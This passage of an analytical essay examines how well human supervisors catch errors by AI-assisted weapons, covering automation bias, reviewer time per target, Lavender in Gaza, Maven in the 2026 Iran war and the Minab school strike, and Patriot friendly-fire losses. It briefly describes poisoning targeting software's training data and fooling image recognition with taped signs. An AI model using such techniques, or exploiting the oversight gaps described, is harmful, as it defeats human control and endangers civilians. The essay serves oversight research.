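A supervisor who answers before seeing the machine's answer has their own judgment to compare with it. The cadets did this and rarely switched to the AI's wrong answers, while the radiologists had a suggestion in front of them and often accepted it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that answering first made the difference, and Holbrook's participants also answered first and then gave in to the machine. Judging first probably helps most when people can go back to the evidence after the machine disagrees. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before the AI's recommendation appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced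 overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. These measures take time, and a crew defending a ship may not have enough to judge each target from scratch.

Showing people failures during training also helps. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses significantly more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could. Some people still followed a wrong diagnosis. Experiencing an unreliable period had a much larger effect in Parasuraman's experiment, though no army would make a weapon unreliable to get it. People who had been through such a period caught 82% of the faults the automation missed, compared with 33% for the others.

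An army could instead make errors seem more common. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept searchers alert during periods when targets were rare. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An army could insert false targets into the display of a weapon that waits for approval, and record who rejects them. This would keep supervisors in practice and measure *n* at the same time. Inserting false targets would be riskier with a weapon defending a base, where they might distract the crew from a real one.

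Another remedy is to show the supervisor how confident the machine is in each case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a simulator, with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence change from moment to moment, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This is good evidence from trained operators in a realistic task. But the remedy depends on the machine being less confident when it is wrong, and a weapon may still be highly confident when it misidentifies an unfamiliar object or a decoy.

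Explanations are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much thought, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, the think tank where Kahn works, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards so that users understand what a system can and cannot do.

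Shorter watches are the simplest remedy. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers. They add that overseers need regular practice at doing the task themselves, because people who only supervise gradually lose the skill to recognize mistakes. For a weapon's supervisor, that practice would mean identifying targets without the weapon's help.

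### A range for *n*

For people who had some evidence of their own, the experiments support an *n* of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. It was lowest for the inexperienced radiologists and highest for the people who had learned to expect an unreliable monitor. It was 0.35 for the students who followed the flying aid against their gauges, about 0.45 for the experienced radiologists and about 0.7 for the West Point cadets. Without independent evidence, *n* can be no higher than the share of correct attacks that the supervisor blocks, so it is close to zero for a supervisor who usually approves.

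The range reflects differences between experiments and is not a confidence interval for any real crew. In most of these experiments the machine was wrong far more often than a fielded weapon would be, and the participants were not under fire. Rarer errors would probably lower *n*, as would time pressure, under which people detect fewer of an AI's mistakes. But crews have advantages the participants lacked, including months of training, colleagues to ask and reports from other units. Since nobody has published a test of trained weapon crews with rare planted errors, there is no good basis for choosing a single figure within the range.

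If the link works for 90% of wrong attacks and 70% of stops come in time, as in the earlier example, the catch rate is 13% when *n* is 0.2 and 50% when *n* is 0.8.

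## One supervisor for many targets or many weapons

The people in those experiments mostly judged one case at a time. In a war, a supervisor may have hundreds of targets to approve or dozens of drones to watch, and *n* depends partly on how much time the supervisor can give each one.

### Time per target

For a team that approves attacks, the average time is easy to work out:

time per target = reviewers × hours ÷ targets

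A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers, each working ten hours a day, has 200 hours a day to review targets. It can spend two hours on each target if there are 100 a day, 12 minutes if there are 1,000, and 20 seconds if there are 36,000. If two people have to check every target separately, these times halve.

The average time spent per target can also be a poor measure of what a review achieves. Suppose it takes half an hour to compare old and new satellite pictures of a building, and a shorter look finds nothing. A team with time to make this comparison for 400 of 1,000 targets can find the errors among those and postpone the other 600. If it instead spreads its day evenly over all 1,000, it will miss every error that the comparison would have revealed. Reviewing every target briefly can therefore be the worst use of the time, although it lets a commander say that somebody reviewed them all.

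The same formula gives the number of people needed for a careful review. At two hours per target, 1,000 targets take 2,000 hours, or one ten-hour day for 200 people. A large military could probably find that many reviewers. It could also start earlier or strike fewer targets, so a long target list does not by itself force quick reviews.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known case of quick review involves Lavender, software that the Israeli military has reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as targets. Lavender recommends targets, and people decide whether to bomb them. It is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and the case is evidence only about quick human approval of targets.

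Most of what is publicly known about Lavender's use comes from Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the two groups' military wings have no women.

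The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people cleared for attack, and that it uses no AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, but gives no figure for how long they spend doing so. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that another Israeli intelligence source had told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

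Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that his magazine, Fortune, could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders, but that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

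If the officers are right that each check took 20 seconds, checking 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours, or little more than one working day for the hypothetical team of 20. A 10% error rate on a list that long would mean 3,700 people marked by mistake, though the army did not necessarily attack them all. One officer said they lowered the score needed for an attack on days when they ran short of targets, so the error rate may have risen above 10% at times.

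Checking that the target is male catches women whom the software marked by mistake, but it doesn't catch men marked by mistake. The same officer said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. A quick check can therefore stop one kind of error almost every time and still miss the most common kind.

The number of targets alone doesn't explain why each check was so short. Even 90 checks of 20 seconds take half an hour, so the officer could have spent much longer on each target unless other duties filled his day. Another officer defended the short checks by saying that junior militants were not worth the time. If that was the policy, hiring more reviewers would have changed little.

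Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If they are right, much of the harm would have remained even if a reviewer had spotted every mistaken identity, because commanders had accepted those civilian deaths in advance. The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually and does not carry out attacks with excessive collateral damage.

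### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Like Lavender, Maven recommends targets but does not attack them.

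Reports differ on how many targets came from AI. Military Times says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a New York Times story republished by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

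Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Neither the number of people who reviewed the targets nor the time they took appears to be public, so outsiders cannot calculate the time per target. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts can assess the AI's recommendations and intervene.

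Military Times also reports, citing Defense Department data, that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. The share of targets that were wrong could differ from 40%, because Maven can misidentify many objects that no one attacks. It can also identify every object correctly while a database lists the wrong purpose for a building.

An error of the second kind seems to have contributed to the deadliest known mistake of the war. On the first day, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. The New Indian Express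 reports that an analyst noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Egypt Independent reported that investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In October, The Straits Times reported that officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

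The public therefore knows about the findings only through leaks. Bloomberg reported that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that there is no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault. In March, officials had thought new technology was an unlikely cause. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, but this is a second-hand account from a minor outlet. Nothing published so far establishes that an AI chose the school by itself.

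A UN-backed fact-finding mission has separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and the town of Lamerd. Hindustan Times' summary of the mission's report does not mention AI.

The leaks fit the formula for time per target. According to Hindustan Times, officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalize the very long list of targets. They also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff.

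But more time with the same file might not have helped. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They could also have searched outside the military's own data, since the school had a website and was active on social media. Nobody knows whether such a search would have led them to this school, but spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which nine people could finish in a ten-hour day.

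### How many weapons one person can manage

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues, who study how people work with robots, developed a formula in the early 2000s for the number of machines that one person can manage:

machines per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. If a drone can search alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its operator can attend to five other drones in the meantime and so manage six in total.

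This is a best case because it assumes that the drones are alike and don't affect one another, that they never need help at the same moment, and that the operator switches between them instantly and has no other work. In practice, drones have to wait, so Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone in the example waits one minute on average, the answer falls from six to 5 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can manage only three.

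One simulation study predicted how many unmanned aircraft one person could supervise. Aircraft had to wait while the operator got reoriented, while the operator dealt with other aircraft, and until the operator noticed that they needed attention. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was going on.

Queues also grow faster than the number of drones. Suppose each drone proposes attacks at random, on average once every ten minutes, and each review takes 30 seconds. With ten drones, the supervisor is busy half the time and a proposal waits about 15 seconds on average. With 18 drones, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to about two and a quarter minutes. With a human in the loop, a long queue means some attacks don't happen because the targets move away while the drones wait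 for approval. Drones with a human on the loop don't wait, so they carry out some attacks that the supervisor never reviews.

The formula also measures useful work, not safety. A drone that can search and attack for an hour without help has a neglect time of 60 minutes, so one person could manage 61 of them if each needed one minute of attention. Better software lets one person run more weapons but gives that person no more time to check what they attack.

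The number of separate targets matters more for review than the number of drones, but claims about drone groups often don't distinguish the two. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. One person can plausibly tell 200 drones where to fly, because a single order can go to all of them. But if the 200 drones found separate targets over ten minutes, the soldier would have three seconds for each, less than the five-second minimum that ARI proposes. If they all attacked the same column of tanks, one look might be enough.

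Trials with one person in charge of many robots have mostly tested whether that person can control them. In a US exercise in 2021, a single commander supervised more than 100 air and ground robots and often became overloaded for a few minutes at a time. The robots were not killing anyone, so the exercise could not show how many wrong attacks the commander would have caught.

The ratios in combat have been much lower. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2025, described a Ukrainian unit that used software from the company Swarmer. It usually sent out three drones together, one to scout and two to drop bombs. A planner, a drone operator and a navigator ran each mission, which would otherwise have taken nine people, so the unit still had one person for each drone. Other units had used the software with up to eight drones, and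 Swarmer had tested it with 25.

### Supervision by exception

If a person cannot review every attack, the weapon could attack on its own when its software is confident of a target and refer the doubtful targets to a person. Suppose the invented team has 1,000 targets a day, of which 20 are wrong, and the software refers the 100 it is least sure about. Reviewers can then spend two hours on each referred target instead of 12 minutes. If eight of the 20 wrong targets are among those referred, 8% of the targets they review are wrong, compared with 2% of the full list. The higher rate should also help reviewers stay alert.

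The other 12 errors never reach anyone. Even perfect reviewers would catch only eight of the 20, or 40%. More generally:

catch rate = share of wrong attacks referred × share of those that reviewers recognize

Whether supervision by exception catches more errors than a quick look at every target depends on how many of its own mistakes the software refers and how many of those the reviewers recognize. For example, reviewers might recognize 80% of wrong targets in two hours and 30% in 12 minutes. If the software refers eight of the 20 wrong targets, supervision by exception catches 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of them, about the same as the quick look's 30%. If the software refers only four, supervision by exception catches 16%. At these recognition rates, the software has to refer more than 37.5% of its mistakes for supervision by exception to catch more than the quick look.

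There are good reasons to expect many confident mistakes. ARI argues that software trained in one place will give confident wrong answers in another, and that neither the software nor its operators can reliably flag them at the time. Maven's image recognition was at first trained mainly on data from the Middle East, and it was not useful in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. An enemy can also cause confident errors on purpose. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system confidently read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy who knows that doubtful cases go to a person has an extra reason to look for tricks that make the software confidently wrong.

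Out-of-date records cause the same problem. If every file the software can access calls a building a naval base, nothing in the data will trigger a warning. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence were, in effect, supervising by exception and taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-check the intelligence behind targets, according to a source cited by Hindustan Times. These tools may catch contradictions between files, but not an error that all the files share.

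Supervisors can also lose track of a system that rarely needs them. Cummings and Mitchell found that loss of awareness alone cut the number of simulated aircraft one person could manage by 36%, even when the aircraft needed help only in exceptional cases.

Armies could make the method safer by using other rules, as well as the software's confidence, to decide which targets to refer to a person. They could refer every target near a school, every target last checked more than a year ago, and every target in the first weeks in a new region. If the database recorded the date of the last check, the age rule would probably have sent the Minab school to a reviewer. The army could also refer some confident cases at random. In the example, a random tenth of the 900 confident targets would have about a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors. This would stop few wrong attacks, but it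 could show the army that its software makes confident mistakes and roughly how often. It would also nearly double the number of referred targets, so reviewers would have about one hour for each instead of two.

### Where brief approval stops working

No published experiment varies the number of military targets and measures how many errors reviewers catch, so there is no general cut-off. But some kinds of error take longer to find than others, so the table gives, for each kind, the most targets the invented team could check in a day. The first checking time is roughly what the West Point cadets had for each picture, the second comes from Abraham's source, and the others are rough guesses.

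| Check | Time | Targets per day for 20 reviewers | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize an object in a clear picture | 10 seconds | 72,000 | The wrong kind of object |
| Tell a man's voice from a woman's | 20 seconds | 36,000 | Women marked by mistake |
| Search maps and websites | 5 minutes | 2,400 | Schools and clinics with a public presence |
| Compare old and new satellite pictures | 30 minutes | 400 | Buildings that have changed use |
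| Go through the raw intelligence on a person | 2 hours | 100 | A phone that now belongs to someone else |

The first two limits are too high in practice, because nobody stays alert through thousands of quick decisions a day. Brief approval can still catch errors across many targets if the screen shows them clearly, such as a bulldozer labelled as a tank. At ten seconds each, a supervisor could check 60 such pictures in ten minutes and probably catch a good share of the mistakes.

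By these guesses, the limit is far lower for errors about who a person is or what a building is used for, somewhere between five and 20 targets a day for each reviewer. The officer who approved dozens of people a day exceeded this limit. For the opening day in Iran, reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would have taken 50 reviewers ten hours each, which they could have spread over the weeks before the war.

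## Whether there is time to stop the weapon

Even a supervisor who has only one target to watch and sees clearly that the attack is wrong may be too late to stop it. In the catch-rate formula, *s* is the probability that a stop takes effect in time once the supervisor has judged an attack wrong. It depends partly on how long that judgment took, because a slower judgment leaves less time to stop the weapon.

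### The time budget

A stop comes in time only if:

detect + decide + transmit + take effect < time to impact

To stop the weapon, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and give the command. The command then takes time to travel over the link, and the weapon takes time to turn away or destroy itself. Time to impact starts when the weapon launches or turns toward its target, or when someone could first have seen the mistake, if that is later.

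In an invented example, an air-defence battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. The aircraft is flying toward the battery at 250 metres a second, and the radar detects it 30 kilometres away. The software takes eight seconds to classify it as a missile, then launches an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second. The interceptor hits about 22 seconds after launch, so a crew that needs 17 seconds to stop it has about five seconds to spare. If a hill hides the aircraft until it is 15 kilometres away, the interceptor hits about ten seconds after launch, before the same crew can stop it.

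A loitering drone gives its supervisor more time. At 100 kilometres an hour, it takes 72 seconds to reach a bus two kilometres away that it has mistaken for an army lorry. Even a supervisor who is busy with something else can probably stop it. But if dust hides the bus until the last 500 metres, only 18 seconds remain.

| Seconds | Aircraft first seen at 30 km | Aircraft first seen at 15 km | Bus visible at 2 km | Bus visible at 500 m |
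|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Decide | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Transmit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Take effect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total needed | 17 | 17 | 30 | 30 |
| Time to impact | 22 | 10 | 72 | 18 |

Designers can also give a drone's supervisor more time by making the drone circle until someone has looked at the target. Circling uses some of the drone's battery or fuel, and the target may leave, but the supervisor no longer has to rush to stop the drone before it strikes.

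An air-defence crew can't wait like this if the threat is real. Suppose the crew has to approve each shot, a missile is approaching at 900 metres a second, and the interceptor must hit it at least five kilometres away. If the radar first sees the missile at 30 kilometres, the crew has about 15 seconds to approve the shot after the software has labelled the target. If the radar first sees it at 20 kilometres, the crew has less than four. But if the object is an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, first seen at 30 kilometres, the crew could safely take 87 seconds. Only a crew that already doubts the label would know this, so a label that misidentifies the target also makes the crew think it has less time than it does.

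Scharre retells a case from the Kosovo war in which a person stopped an attack seconds before impact. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the suspected location of a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered it using the infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away.

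He had nine seconds to recognize the steeple and decide, and the weapon could respond within three. But he was already steering and watching a single target, so he did not have to take over from a machine. A supervisor usually does, and that takes longer. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people who only monitor an automated system are slower to notice a problem and take control. An Army general described a Patriot crew's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

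### The Tornado

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. Hawley writes that the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence the engagement. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to misidentify. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

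During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriots' job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee that investigated the Patriot's performance.

A British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. A Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft through a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which should have corrected the mistake. British investigators suspected that the Tornado's IFF equipment had lost power, although it appeared to the crew to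 be working normally, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

The Patriot crew could not see the aircraft. The control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile and received no friendly reply to contradict it. Scharre writes that the operator accepted the classification and authorized the shot. The Patriot missile killed both members of the Tornado's crew.

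Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", in line with existing procedures. British investigators identified the self-defence rules as a key factor, along with the system's classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the crew's training.

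For 12 years, the Army had trained the officers who control Patriot fire mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The crew had probably had little practice in doubting that a target was a missile, and such doubt would have saved the Tornado.

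Accounts differ on which mode the Patriot was in. Scharre says it was in semi-autonomous mode, while FlightGlobal says it was in "autonomous mode" and links this to the battery's communications equipment. FlightGlobal's phrase may therefore mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. This would fit the Defense Science Board's remark that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with nobody outside to correct it.

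It is also unclear how long the crew had. ARI, citing Hawley, says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the web edition of Hawley's essay gives no time in seconds. If the figure is right, the time to decide whether to fire was even shorter, because the figure includes the missile's flight.

### The F-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. Hawley describes how they tried to get one and what followed:

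1. Crews kept their launchers on standby, which blocked firing, but left the system in automatic mode.
2. On 2 April, a Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference.
3. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare.
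4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. The missile switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where its target should have been. It found an American F-18 and hit it.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004). He died instantly. Scharre is less certain than Hawley about the last step, saying only that the seeker may have locked on to the F-18 because it was nearby.

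Standby was supposed to put a person back in the loop, but the tactical director did not realize that his order was the approval to fire. Once the launchers were ready, the crews were only on the loop. An Army board later thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He thinks the launch crew never knew for certain that they had shot at an F-18, and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

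*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation traced the loss of the jet to operators at two Patriot batteries. If interference created the same false missile on both batteries' screens, a crew that took the time to check with the other battery would have become more confident but no more accurate, because each would have seemed to confirm the other's mistake.

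### Few missiles and many aircraft

Nine of the Patriot's 11 engagements were against real ballistic missiles, and the other two were the losses. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine as successful interceptions and the other as a probable one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile engaged.

The board put the number of Patriot batteries at 60, though it also mentioned up to 40 American and 22 allied batteries. The U.S. Army (2004) counted 41 active-duty American and 13 coalition batteries, a total of 54. The earlier figure of millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft holds whichever count is used.

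With so many friendly aircraft, even an excellent classifier can have a large share of false alarms. If it mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties, alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The Army had trained crews to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack, where most alarms are real. The board considered this a poor match for a war with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles.

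### Whether people prevented mass friendly fire

Scharre infers that human involvement kept these incidents from growing into mass friendly fire. Crews could halt the Patriot by putting launchers on standby, leaving automatic mode or aborting a missile in flight. After the F-18 loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire even in self-defence without its specific approval. Hawley reports that no Patriot fired again during the war.

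The mistakes could also have recurred. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, according to Scharre, and Hawley heard stories of close calls from the 1991 Gulf War. Even the fault behind the F-18 loss, which Scharre considers a rarity, may not have been unique. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that operators in Iraq saw other false targets that the system identified as ballistic missiles. A witness quoted in the article remembered a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting "Don't shoot!" If the crew was about to fire at a false target, a person may have prevented a wrong shot, though the technician who noticed the problem was not supervising the weapon.

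However, nobody stopped either missile that hit an aircraft. The first corrective measure did not prevent the second loss, and arguably contributed to it, because it turned an order to get ready into an order to fire. The Air Force's ban came more than ten days after the Tornado loss, which weakens the claim that people regained control quickly.

Crews often have too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives, so the ban effectively took the Patriots out of the war. Luckily, as Hawley puts it, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. If Iraq had launched another nine, the ban might have saved aircraft but led to more deaths on the ground.

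Nobody knows how many aircraft unsupervised Patriots would have shot down. At a rate of one per 10,000 sorties, the coalition would have lost about four aircraft, and people saved two. At one per 1,000, it would have lost 41, and people saved 39. Only the second case would be mass friendly fire. The training incidents suggest that the rate without people would have been higher than the actual rate of about one per 20,000. But exercises often include hard cases on purpose, so they don't show how much higher.

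Scharre imagines an unsupervised Patriot that nobody can watch or halt while it operates. But even if no crew were watching, commanders would have noticed missing aircraft and tried to switch the batteries off. The Air Force's ban likewise came from outside the batteries, after the harm, and it would have worked almost as well for a weapon with no crew, provided someone could still switch it off. The Patriot record is therefore fairly good evidence that an army can withdraw a weapon that keeps making mistakes, but weak evidence that the person at the console limits the damage.

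Hawley goes further and says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. After 2003, the Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. The Defense Science Board was more hopeful about human control and recommended giving operators more of it.

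### Failures that spread

A crew that halts its own launcher does not stop other launchers with the same flaw. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Nobody had foreseen the problem, and testing had not revealed it.

To stop a shared failure, people have to realize that separate accidents have the same cause and then warn everyone who uses the weapon. Suppose 100 launchers share a flaw, and each shoots at a friendly aircraft about once every ten hours. One crew learns after five minutes what it has hit. Its report takes ten minutes to reach headquarters, which needs another 20 to conclude that every launcher has the flaw, and the order to stop takes five. By then, 40 minutes after the first wrong shot, the launchers have shot at friendly aircraft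 about seven times. Without the order, they would have done so about 240 times in a day, so the order prevents 97% of that day's harm.

Suppose that one signal makes all 100 launchers fire within a minute. The order arrives 39 minutes too late, and each crew can at best prevent its own second shot. People can therefore contain a shared flaw much better when it appears gradually than when it appears everywhere at once. The Patriot errors of 2003 were gradual, so they don't show how people would cope with a simultaneous failure. The Defense Science Board found that even a battery's link with its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak, so a real warning could easily take longer than 40 minutes.

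An enemy who can hack a weapon can choose when to do it, and would probably prefer to make many fail at once, since waiting until a battle could do more harm than revealing the flaw on one weapon first. Scharre points to two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could take over the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. People are harder to turn against their own side, because a crew that received its own base's coordinates as a target would probably dismiss them as an error.

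ARI warns that an enemy could also tamper with the data used to train targeting software. Every copy of the software might then consistently misidentify a certain kind of vehicle. ARI says that neither the weapon nor its operator could detect this in real time, because the software would be working as trained. That claim seems too strong for an operator who has a clear picture of the vehicle, but it is plausible for one who sees only a symbol.

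One side's failure can also trigger the enemy's weapons. Suppose two groups of autonomous drones face each other, each programmed to answer fire after two seconds with twice as many shots. One drone fires by mistake. The other side fires two shots, the first side answers with four, and so on. After 20 seconds they have fired more than 2,000 shots, if they have enough ammunition. Both groups have worked as programmed since the first shot, and a supervisor on either side who looks up after 20 seconds will see an enemy attack.

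### The crash of 2010

Financial markets have already had accidents of this kind. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators first blamed a program that was selling on a large scale without regard to price or time. It completed a sale within 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed.

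Scharre notes that this explanation is contested. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent research suggests that several causes combined, but in most accounts automated trading at least made the crash worse. People supervised the trading programs, but the programs could do a lot of damage before anyone understood what was happening.

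An automatic halt worked faster. During the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed. The pause was far too short for anyone to investigate the cause, but it interrupted the chain of programs reacting to one another. Regulators later introduced more of these halts. There are several on an average day, and there were more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. Small crashes still happen, but the halts limit them.

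An exchange can do this because every order passes through it. It can stop buyers and sellers at the same moment, so nobody loses by obeying, and it can cancel some trades afterwards. In war, as Scharre says, there is no arbiter to call "time out". No third party controls both sides' weapons, and neither side has much reason to believe an enemy who claims an attack was a software error. A side that pauses alone may be hit while it waits. In the example with two drone groups, a pause after five seconds would limit the fighting to seven shots, but only if both sides paused.

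Armies can still build halts into their own weapons, as with the launcher that stops after a few shots. This would limit the damage from a weapon that fails by itself. But many market halts happen on the most turbulent days, and a weapon's halts would probably stop it during a large attack, when its owners most need it. An enemy could also trigger the halts with cheap decoys. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh the losses from these halts against the runaway failure they prevent.

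### What a person can check in five seconds

ARI's five-second minimum, proposed in April 2026, would also build a pause into weapons, but its purpose is to give a person time to think. The rule would exempt urgent defence. Commanders could also waive it if a mission required that, but they would have to notify Congress.

ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people grasp what is going on around them. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, keep gaining understanding until about seven, and gain little after that. One of the studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road itself, a supervisor who has only an icon gains nothing from looking at it for longer.

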